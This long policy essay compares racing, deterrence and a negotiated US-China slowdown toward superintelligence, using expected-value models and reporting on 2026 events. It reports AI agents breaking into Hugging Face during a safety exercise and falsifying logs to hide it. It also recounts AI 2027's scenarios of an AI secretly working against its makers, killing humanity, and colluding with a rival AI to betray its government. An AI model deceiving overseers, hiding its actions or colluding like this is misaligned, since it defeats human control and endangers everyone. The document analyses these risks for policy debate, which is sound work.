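# Racing, deterrence or a negotiated slowdown: how to compare the paths to superintelligence open to the US and China

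## The choice facing the United States and China

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it yet. President Donald Trump ranks the United States first in AI and China second, with no other country close, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. If that is roughly right, what these two governments do, separately or together, will largely determine whether and how superintelligence is built.

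Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of SI may mean an ordinary chatbot. Researchers mostly still use "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense.

A state with superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. This requires much more than an ordinary military edge, because a weaker state with nuclear weapons can normally still deter an attack. The state might also lose control of its superintelligence, meaning that AI systems would pursue goals no government chose and nobody could correct or stop them any longer. It would then matter very little which country owned those systems.

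Both prospects come closer if AI-driven AI research takes hold, with AI systems doing most of the work of designing, coding and testing their successors. The supply of good human researchers has always limited the field's pace. Without that limit, each generation of AI could speed up the arrival of the next. A lead of a few months might then grow much larger, and the people in charge would have less time to examine each system before the next replaced it.

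### Three paths

Racing is a national policy that aims mainly to reach superintelligence before the rival and accepts some loss of caution to do so. A government that races helps its own developers with money, electricity, chips and light regulation, and it may try to slow the rival by denying it chips. Safety work continues, except where it would mean losing the lead.

Deterrence here means preventing a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack the project. The threatened action could range from a cyberattack that spoils a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to a missile strike on a data center. The best-known scheme is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025.

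A negotiated slowdown is an agreement between the two states to limit the speed or level of AI development. A moratorium is a full halt. Either kind of agreement needs verification, the methods each side uses to check that the other is complying. Both states must consent to an agreement, whereas either could start racing or making threats on its own.

Governments can mix these. A state may race while it negotiates, or threaten sabotage in order to bring the other side to the table.

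### Comparing gambles

None of the paths has a certain result, so comparing them means comparing gambles. The usual method is to calculate each path's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products.

In a made-up case, a bold policy has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 points and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −500. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 40. A cautious policy brings 50 points for certain, so it has the higher expected value, even though the bold policy would turn out better nine times in ten. If the chance of disaster is 5% instead, the bold policy's expected value rises to 95 − 25 = 70, which is higher than the cautious policy's. The two policies are equal when the chance of disaster is one in twelve, or about 8.3%.

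The chance of disaster is an input to this calculation, so somebody must supply an estimate. Its break-even value, at which the two options have equal expected value, is one in twelve, or about 8%. Two people who agree on the arithmetic can therefore recommend opposite policies because one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 10%. Much of the disagreement over racing and slowing down is of this kind.

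The sum leaves out one thing, which is that a rival reacts. Game theory has two simple models of how.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A promise of restraint alone does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. The two may still race because each fears the other's plans, but good evidence about those plans can be enough to stop them.

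An observer who sees two states racing cannot tell from that alone which game they are playing.

### The September calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), his two main reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

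He wanted AI companies to take in outside evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices, and he said Anthropic would do this whatever the others did, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But he did not think one company's restraint would be enough. He also asked for safety standards coordinated among democratic governments, and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" like China, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. Several of his competitors publicly agreed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He said the companies would need Washington's help with international coordination.

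Trump turned them down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland. On September 14 he wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased nobody but China. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would pull ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote instead that if the unreleased models were that frightening, the companies should slow down and stop pretending they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced huge product-liability exposure.

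Sacks may well be right about mixed motives, but the danger could still be real. Trump's and Johnson's objection matters more to the choice between the paths. It applies to a pause that American companies make alone, but it is much weaker against a slowdown that China joins, which is what Amodei's request for negotiations pointed toward. Whether China would join and then keep its word is a separate question.

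### The Washington summit

Less than two weeks later, Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on a state visit. The two governments had already agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

Trump set low expectations. He wrote beforehand that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that this was China's position too, Mint reported. Xi's public remarks in Washington were about control rather than speed. He said that the two countries had both the capability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control. He also described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not a contest with winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. His remarks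 differ from the view that "whoever wins AI, wins", but he did not call for a slowdown in them.

On September 25, the White House announced that the two countries had established a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the official fact sheet (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was to take place by November. The two sides also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people have likened to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

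The White House did not specify what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, suggested accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that before either government can warn the other, it needs a domestic system that requires its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments then have to agree on a threshold.

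Even a well-run channel would carry news of an accident only after it happened, and would not limit what either side builds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He reasoned that the United States is ahead, while China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in talking, as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build some confidence.

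American officials have been explicit about the limits they want on the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control".

### Shenzhen and the chip controls

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the incident channel, said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks. He said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel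 and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

As of December 5, there seems to be no public report that the Dialogue itself met separately in November, though officials could have held a session without announcing it. The conversation between the two presidents is on record.

Xi used the meeting to ask for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The only new point of substance came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously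 in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. An oral understanding that one side has described on a news program is weak evidence of a commitment. It also concerns the use of AI in war and leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition, in which "We must stay ahead."

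Trump's statements that week are hard to reconcile. At APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, calling the technology "almost completely good" but adding that "we have to watch it". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. On November 20 he announced "joint guardrails", and in the same press conference repeated that whoever wins SI wins. His tone is softer than in September, when he presented himself as the only guardrail required, but his stated aim has not changed. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

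Meanwhile, the United States has kept and tightened its export controls on the advanced chips that AI developers need. The best chip Chinese buyers can get is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and only with a license. Bessent said few Chinese orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department also restricted remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent computing power in data centers abroad instead of buying the chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the department that leads the AI safety talks with Beijing also helped with the latest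 attempt to hold back Chinese AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

Trump and Xi could next meet at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), from the Russian news site aif.ru. The United States, which holds the group's presidency this year, has already asked the other members not to use the G20 to govern AI.

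## The possible outcomes and how good or bad each is

A government can choose a path but not its outcome, which also depends on what the other government does and how the technology turns out. An American decision to race might end with a superintelligence that obeys Washington, one that obeys Beijing, a war, or AI systems that obey nobody. Most public argument is about how likely each outcome is. How good or bad people judge each outcome to be can change their ranking of the paths just as much, but they often leave those judgments unstated.

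### Six outcomes

At least six outcomes need a value:

- A safe transition with shared power. Several countries have superintelligence, humans control all of it, and no country dominates the rest.
- A safe win by one's own side. "Safe" means only that the AI obeys its owners.
- A safe win by the rival, in the same thin sense of "safe".
- A major war, which could be anything from missile strikes on data centers to a nuclear exchange.
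- Loss of control, which could mean extinction, or a humanity that survives without power over its own future.
- A long delay, in which nobody builds superintelligence for decades and people go without its benefits.

The list is rough, and each entry covers a wide range. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warned that under shared power, which sounds like the best of the six outcomes, several powers with strong AI might balance one another abroad while each represses its own people. Loss of control can also be gradual. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a version in which every AI system does what its user wants, but competition pushes people to hand over one decision after another to AI until society no longer responds to people.

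### Whose interests count

A national standpoint counts only the interests of one country. The standpoint philosophers call person-affecting counts everyone now alive, in any country. An impersonal standpoint also counts people who might live later, who could vastly outnumber the eight billion alive today.

Racing could serve a nation's interest without being morally right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that these are separate claims. The moral claim requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world than the alternatives.

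The table gives a rough valuation of each outcome from each standpoint.

| Outcome | One nation | Everyone now alive | All future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared power | Good, but less than a win | Very good if the benefits spread | Very good if bad governments can still fall |
| Own side wins | Best | Good if the winner shares | Depends on whether anybody can later remove the winner |
| Rival wins | Very bad, perhaps the worst | Depends on how the rival rules and what it shares | Depends on how long its rule lasts |
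| Major war | Disastrous | Bad in proportion to the deaths | Bad, but survivors might rebuild |
| Loss of control | Disastrous | Bad in proportion to the deaths | Worst, even if people survive |
| Long delay | Bad if the rival does not wait | Very bad for the old and sick | Cheap, unless it becomes permanent |

The last two columns can differ sharply. A war that kills half of humanity is about half as bad as extinction for people now alive, but far less than half as bad for future generations if the survivors recover. A superintelligence that takes over and leaves everyone comfortable might do rather little harm to the living but deprive their descendants of nearly everything.

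### A 10% risk of extinction, or certain rule by the rival

Suppose a government has only two options. It can build superintelligence now, with a 90% chance of a safe win and a 10% chance of extinction, or it can hold back and the rival will certainly rule. If extinction is valued at 0 and a safe win at 100, building has an expected value of 90, so it is the better option for anyone who values the rival's rule at less than 90. In general, the highest extinction risk worth accepting is 1 − (value of the rival's rule ÷ value of a safe win). That is 50% for someone who values the rival's rule at 50, and 5% for someone who values it at 95.

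Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" puts the rival's rule below zero, so no risk is too high to take to avoid it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The calculation above suggests that their warning applies well beyond fanatics, since an official who thinks life under the rival would be only a fifth worse than victory should, by this reasoning, already accept the 10% gamble.

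Hendrycks and colleagues want a limit closer to three in a million, which Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The choice above would justify so low a limit only for someone who thought the rival's rule almost as good as victory. The limit is reasonable because real governments seldom face certain subjugation and can hope for a third option. If holding back means, say, a 10% chance of the rival's rule (worth 50) and otherwise shared power (worth 100), then holding back is worth 95, which is more than the gamble is worth.

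The hard case looks different from each standpoint. An American official may believe that a Chinese victory would end self-government in the United States, put it at 30, and accept a risk of up to 70%. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, while foreigners should worry about whether it is aggressive abroad. The distinction is fair and could raise the official's number a lot. But it is less reassuring about a state with a decisive strategic advantage than about an ordinary power, because that state could become aggressive later and nobody could stop it.

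An official in Beijing can make the same calculation about American rule. If each side then takes a gamble with an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "global Russian roulette".

About four in five people live in neither the US nor China. They would die in an extinction like everyone else, but they have less at stake in which country wins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have about 1,400 with the medicine that a superintelligence could develop. The gamble therefore gives each person an expected 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years. If the rival would share its medicine, its rule gives them 1,400 years for certain, and the gamble is worse unless that rule makes life more than a tenth worse. If the rival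 would keep the medicine for itself, its rule leaves them with 40 years, compared with 1,260 from the gamble. So for most people now alive, what a Chinese or American winner would share may matter more than how it would govern itself.

How bad the rival's rule would be for future generations depends almost entirely on how long it would last. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a regime that made life worthless for 300 years would destroy 0.03% of that future, so preventing it could justify at most a 0.03% risk of extinction. Preventing a regime that made life half as good for the whole million years could justify a risk of up to 50%.

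### Could authoritarian rule become permanent?

Dictatorships have so far been vulnerable to the dictator's death, soldiers who refuse to shoot, and foreign invasion. Amodei argues that AI would remove the most important limit on autocrats, which is that they need people to carry out their orders and people will refuse some of them. Drones would carry out orders that soldiers would refuse. An AI that could read all the world's electronic communications might list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who had never openly said so, and personalized propaganda might win over many of the rest.

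*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could deal with succession by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Loyalty would then not fade over the generations as it does among humans. If the regime also governed the whole world, it would have no foreign competitor to bring it down. The essay concludes that such a government could last an extremely long time.

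*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. A police state works by threats, but it cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing or complying, and it cannot count on the agent to feel any attachment to the regime. Automation also leaves the state with growing numbers of jobless and resentful citizens.

This is a good reason to doubt that a dictator would keep control of his AI. But if he lost control of a superintelligence, his subjects would still not be free. The outcome would change from "the rival wins" to "loss of control", which may be worse. Still, permanent dictatorship requires somebody to solve the control problem extremely well for every generation of AI. A person who thinks control will probably fail should therefore give less weight to permanent Chinese rule as a reason for racing. People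 often raise the two fears together, though the outcomes are to some extent alternatives.

### Concentrated power at home

The tools that would make a Chinese dictatorship hard to overthrow would also be available to an American one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that whatever lets a state dominate its rivals would also give the people who control it unprecedented power over their fellow citizens. They think racing makes this worse because a racing project has to be fast and secret, so the public has no say in it. They think a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

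The scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how this could happen. A company executive and a few security staff could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. Those systems would build the next generation with the same loyalty, and the government would install them in the army and the civil service without knowing whom they served. A president could reach the same position openly, by placing himself at the top of the AI's chain of command.

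The scenario presents this as avoidable and suggests training AI systems to obey the law rather than a person, testing military systems for willingness to help with a coup, and letting many people inspect how officials use the most powerful models. Amodei, who supports arming democracies with AI, also wants limits. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the possible abusers of AI power, and puts AI companies, including by implication his own, further down the list. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason the danger could arise even if nobody sets out to abuse power. States have had to look after their people because they depended on them for work, taxes and soldiers, and a state run and funded by AI systems would depend on its people much less.

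Advocates of racing tend to assume without argument that a decisive American advantage would, other things equal, be good. Mateusz makes this point in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, where he calls the premise the "beneficial US hegemony thesis". The premise may be true. The United States starts out with elections, courts and a free press, which China's government lacks, and these should make an American dictator less likely. But even a smaller chance of dictatorship lowers the value of winning. Take the person who values the rival's rule at 50 and a safe win at 100. If a win has a 40% chance of producing a home-grown dictator who is just as bad, winning is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. The highest risk of extinction this person should tolerate then falls from 50% to 37.5%.

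### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from aging and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about as many deaths as a world war. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because humanity, unlike a person who declines to play, is not currently safe.

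His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. If a successful launch kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is greater than the 40 years expected without a launch, which holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence improves medicine. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

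Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting a year costs a person with 40 years left about a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes only one percentage point of risk, and the model favors an immediate launch. If research halves the risk each year, the first year removes five points. Waiting then pays for about 19 months, by which time the risk is down to roughly 3.4%. These figures come from his formula for the best delay:

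t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many other cases, including these:

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
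| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, long delays are best when the danger is great and safety research makes steady but unspectacular progress. Anyone who cares less about the distant future should wait longer, because centuries of extra life count for less against the risk of dying soon. If the initial risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, a 3% yearly discount rate changes the advice from launching at once to never launching. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

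Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and he does not claim that the models support any particular policy. Even from the standpoint he chose, it is a problem that his simplest model treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Few would accept either in return for 1,400 years of life for whoever survives. His later models allow for some aversion to risk, which lengthens many of the waits but does not change the general pattern. Bostrom's paper mostly favors acceleration, which Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström stands to gain more than most from early life extension, but he fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65.

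A larger difficulty is that the harm a slowdown does to people alive today depends on which AI work it lets continue. Weaker AI could go on improving medicine while superintelligence is delayed, so a ban that also stopped medical AI would do far more harm than one that stopped only the largest training runs. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for it. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait.

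For future generations, delaying superintelligence seems to sacrifice little. Ten years is a hundred-thousandth of a million-year future, so a ten-year wait would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. But waiting carries two risks of its own. First, another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, could end humanity during the wait, when a superintelligence might have prevented it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the one-time danger of launching. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Second, a pause could become a permanent ban, or the apparatus needed to enforce it could push the world toward totalitarian rule. Either could deprive future generations of much of what the delay was meant to protect.

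### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* shows how easily a story can imply how good or bad an outcome is without stating it. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its best AI is working against it, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. The story then splits, and in the "race" ending OpenBrain presses on, the government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually releases a bioweapon that kills all humans.

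In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6 to 4 to stop and reassess. Researchers build a safer system, the US government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power held by the company's American competitors, and the United States regains the lead. By 2030 there are cures for many diseases and poverty is disappearing. A bloodless coup, planned by AI systems and assisted by drones, brings down the Chinese government. Elections follow, and countries join a world government under "obvious U.S. control".

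The "slowdown" refers to OpenBrain's own decision. Talks on a mutual slowdown fail in December 2027, and a few months later the president picks a strategy labeled "We win, they lose". The two sides later reach a treaty, but their AI systems have secretly agreed on different terms, and China's AI betrays the government it is supposed to serve. Of the six outcomes, this ending is a safe win by one's own side for Americans, but for the Chinese leadership it is the rival's victory, close to the worst outcome on the list.

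AI 2027 presents its slowdown ending as an attempt to reach a good outcome from a difficult position, and its summary calls the committee's use of its power "largely good for the world". It raises the question of who rules the future and leaves open whether the committee gives up its power or keeps it indefinitely. It also states that neither ending is a recommendation. Even so, a reader who compares extinction in one ending with cured diseases and rockets in the other has an easy choice, and may not notice that the happy ending includes the overthrow of a foreign government and control of the AI by an unelected group.

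Rodriguez and Cox (2026) described the same two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Their account matches the scenario's summary on what happens but differs on how good or bad it is. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo's team has since described a future it wants. The United States and China make a verified deal, superintelligence arrives only in 2040, and the intervening years are spent solving the control problem and spreading power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". This is also a value judgment, but the team openly states that it prefers shared power to an American victory and accepts some delay to get it.

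## The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever built, that China could still catch up, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also took the dangers of AI seriously, and thought a healthy American lead was the main, perhaps the only, hope of getting through them.

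Others in Washington took a similar position. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the top recommendation of its 2024 report. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every cognitive task, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

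The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). In April 2026, Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on China that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion of capital spending that year, more than twenty times as much. A government project today would therefore probably matter more for its secrecy and central direction than for its money.

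### Four premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, break the case for it into four premises. They write about AGI, but the premises apply equally to superintelligence:

1. Superintelligence is technically feasible soon.
2. A state that controls it while its rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on which state gains that advantage.
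4. The rival is racing, or is likely to.

If all four are true, a state that holds back may end up at its rival's mercy.

Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027 and superintelligence roughly a year later, because AI systems would take over AI research (the one-year figure is from *Summary of Situational Awareness*). Many critics of racing accept that this could happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that its early stages may already be visible in AI engineering's heavy reliance on coding agents.

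Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. A US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's crushed the fourth-largest army in the world in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition's 20 to 30 years did.

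He thought it mattered who won because he feared that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. He wrote that he believed in democracy because he did not know what the right values were, and wanted a world that could still experiment and correct its errors. His argument therefore did not assume that American values were the right ones.

He thought China could outbuild the United States and steal any technology it could not invent. He estimated that Chinese AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He thought American laboratories had better algorithms, but that their security was so poor that China could copy those algorithms or steal a finished model.

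The section "What a lead is worth and whether it would provoke war" covers how large the winner's advantage would be and whether seeking it would provoke an attack. How much it matters who wins depends on the values already discussed. That leaves China's intentions and the claim that a lead improves safety, which is not one of the four premises but which Aschenbrenner's argument relies on heavily.

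Advocates of racing also argue that it would bring the benefits of superintelligence sooner. They add that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so slowing development might slow their work too (discussed in "The chance of losing control and what extra time buys").

### A race to superintelligence or a race for customers

Much of what American officials say about winning fits a different race from Aschenbrenner's. The administration wrote in the Action Plan that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". David Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, has dismissed the idea that AGI will arrive soon as harmful, distracting and all but disproved by events.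 *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by American Global Strategies, a consultancy that supports the plan, describes the race as a marathon in which the United States has to win both at innovation and at getting other countries to adopt its AI.

*The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, reads the Action Plan as describing a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", and the plan's title does suggest one. But market share has no finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call competition for it a race, just as nobody talks of a GDP race. The distinction matters for a slowdown. In a competition for customers, a six-month delay means losing some sales and trying again next year, while in Aschenbrenner's race the same delay might mean losing everything.

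The two races also call for different chip policies. Aschenbrenner praised the export controls. Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and American Global Strategies suggests that controls on general-purpose AI technology may already no longer be useful.

Speakers in 2026 often left it unclear which race they meant. Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" could refer to either. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In the spring, before he took charge of the AI talks with Beijing, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The administration has added to the confusion by habitually calling all AI "super intelligence". Someone who believes only in the race for customers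 has a reason to want light regulation, but no obvious reason to accept a serious risk of losing control of AI.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner expected the period in which AI systems take over AI research to be extremely dangerous. The leading country might need to stop for, say, six months during it, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. On this view, moving fast now builds the lead that would make such caution possible later. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and still finish first, but one only two months ahead would risk being overtaken.

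A close race seems unlikely to be safer than one with a clear leader, so the argument for building a lead has merit. But the lead has to be long enough, and the leader has to be willing to give up some of it to work on safety.

If the leader is L months ahead and has to finish at least M months ahead to have a decisive advantage, it can spend at most L − M months on caution. Aschenbrenner's figures for M range from "mere months", if AI improves explosively, to a couple of years. A six-month pause requires a nine-month lead if M is 3, and an eighteen-month lead if M is 12. If M is 24, even the two-year lead he hopes for leaves no time for caution.

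The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. If its intelligence agencies think the rival is equally likely to be four months behind or twelve, a six-month pause has an even chance of letting the rival take the lead.

Theft can erase a lead almost overnight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects against a determined effort by a major state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and are unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A pause could increase the risk, since spies would have longer to steal the unfinished system from the leader's computers.

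A country can lengthen its lead without developing AI any faster, by guarding its models better or keeping chips from its rival. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. He warns that the US advantage will last only if American and allied policy preserves it. Someone could accept everything Aschenbrenner says about the value of a lead and conclude that the United States needs better model security and tighter export controls, but doesn't need lighter safety rules at home.

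Whether a leader would actually spend its lead is harder to judge. Take some made-up numbers, with a safe win worth 100 and loss of control worth 0. Without a pause, the leader is sure to finish first but runs a 10% risk of losing control, so its position is worth 90. A pause cuts that risk to 5% but gives the rival a chance, q, of getting ahead, and a rival that does so runs the original 10% risk. If the leader values the rival's safe win at 50, pausing is worth

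(1 − q) × 95 + q × 0.9 × 50 = 95 − 50q

which is more than 90 as long as q is below 10%. A leader who puts the rival's win at 90 can accept a q of up to about 36%. One who puts it at 0 should pause only if q is below about 5%.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because the calculation implies that the people most eager to race out of fear of the rival's rule are also the least willing to slow down and use up their lead once they have it.

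A second difficulty is that no single company controls America's lead over China. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and the other between roughly five companies. A company a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of a rival in San Francisco, and if it pauses alone, that rival will overtake it first. A government could solve this by making all the companies pause together. It could also merge their efforts into one project, and this may be the best argument for something like the Commission's proposal.

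The events of September 2026 partly tested whether the United States would use a lead to slow down. Trump said the country was ahead, but he still rejected calls for a slowdown because, he argued, the winner takes all. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would consider a safety regime an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead at the critical moment, and September may have been too early. But Trump's reason for refusing would be stronger as superintelligence came closer, and a different president might find it persuasive too.

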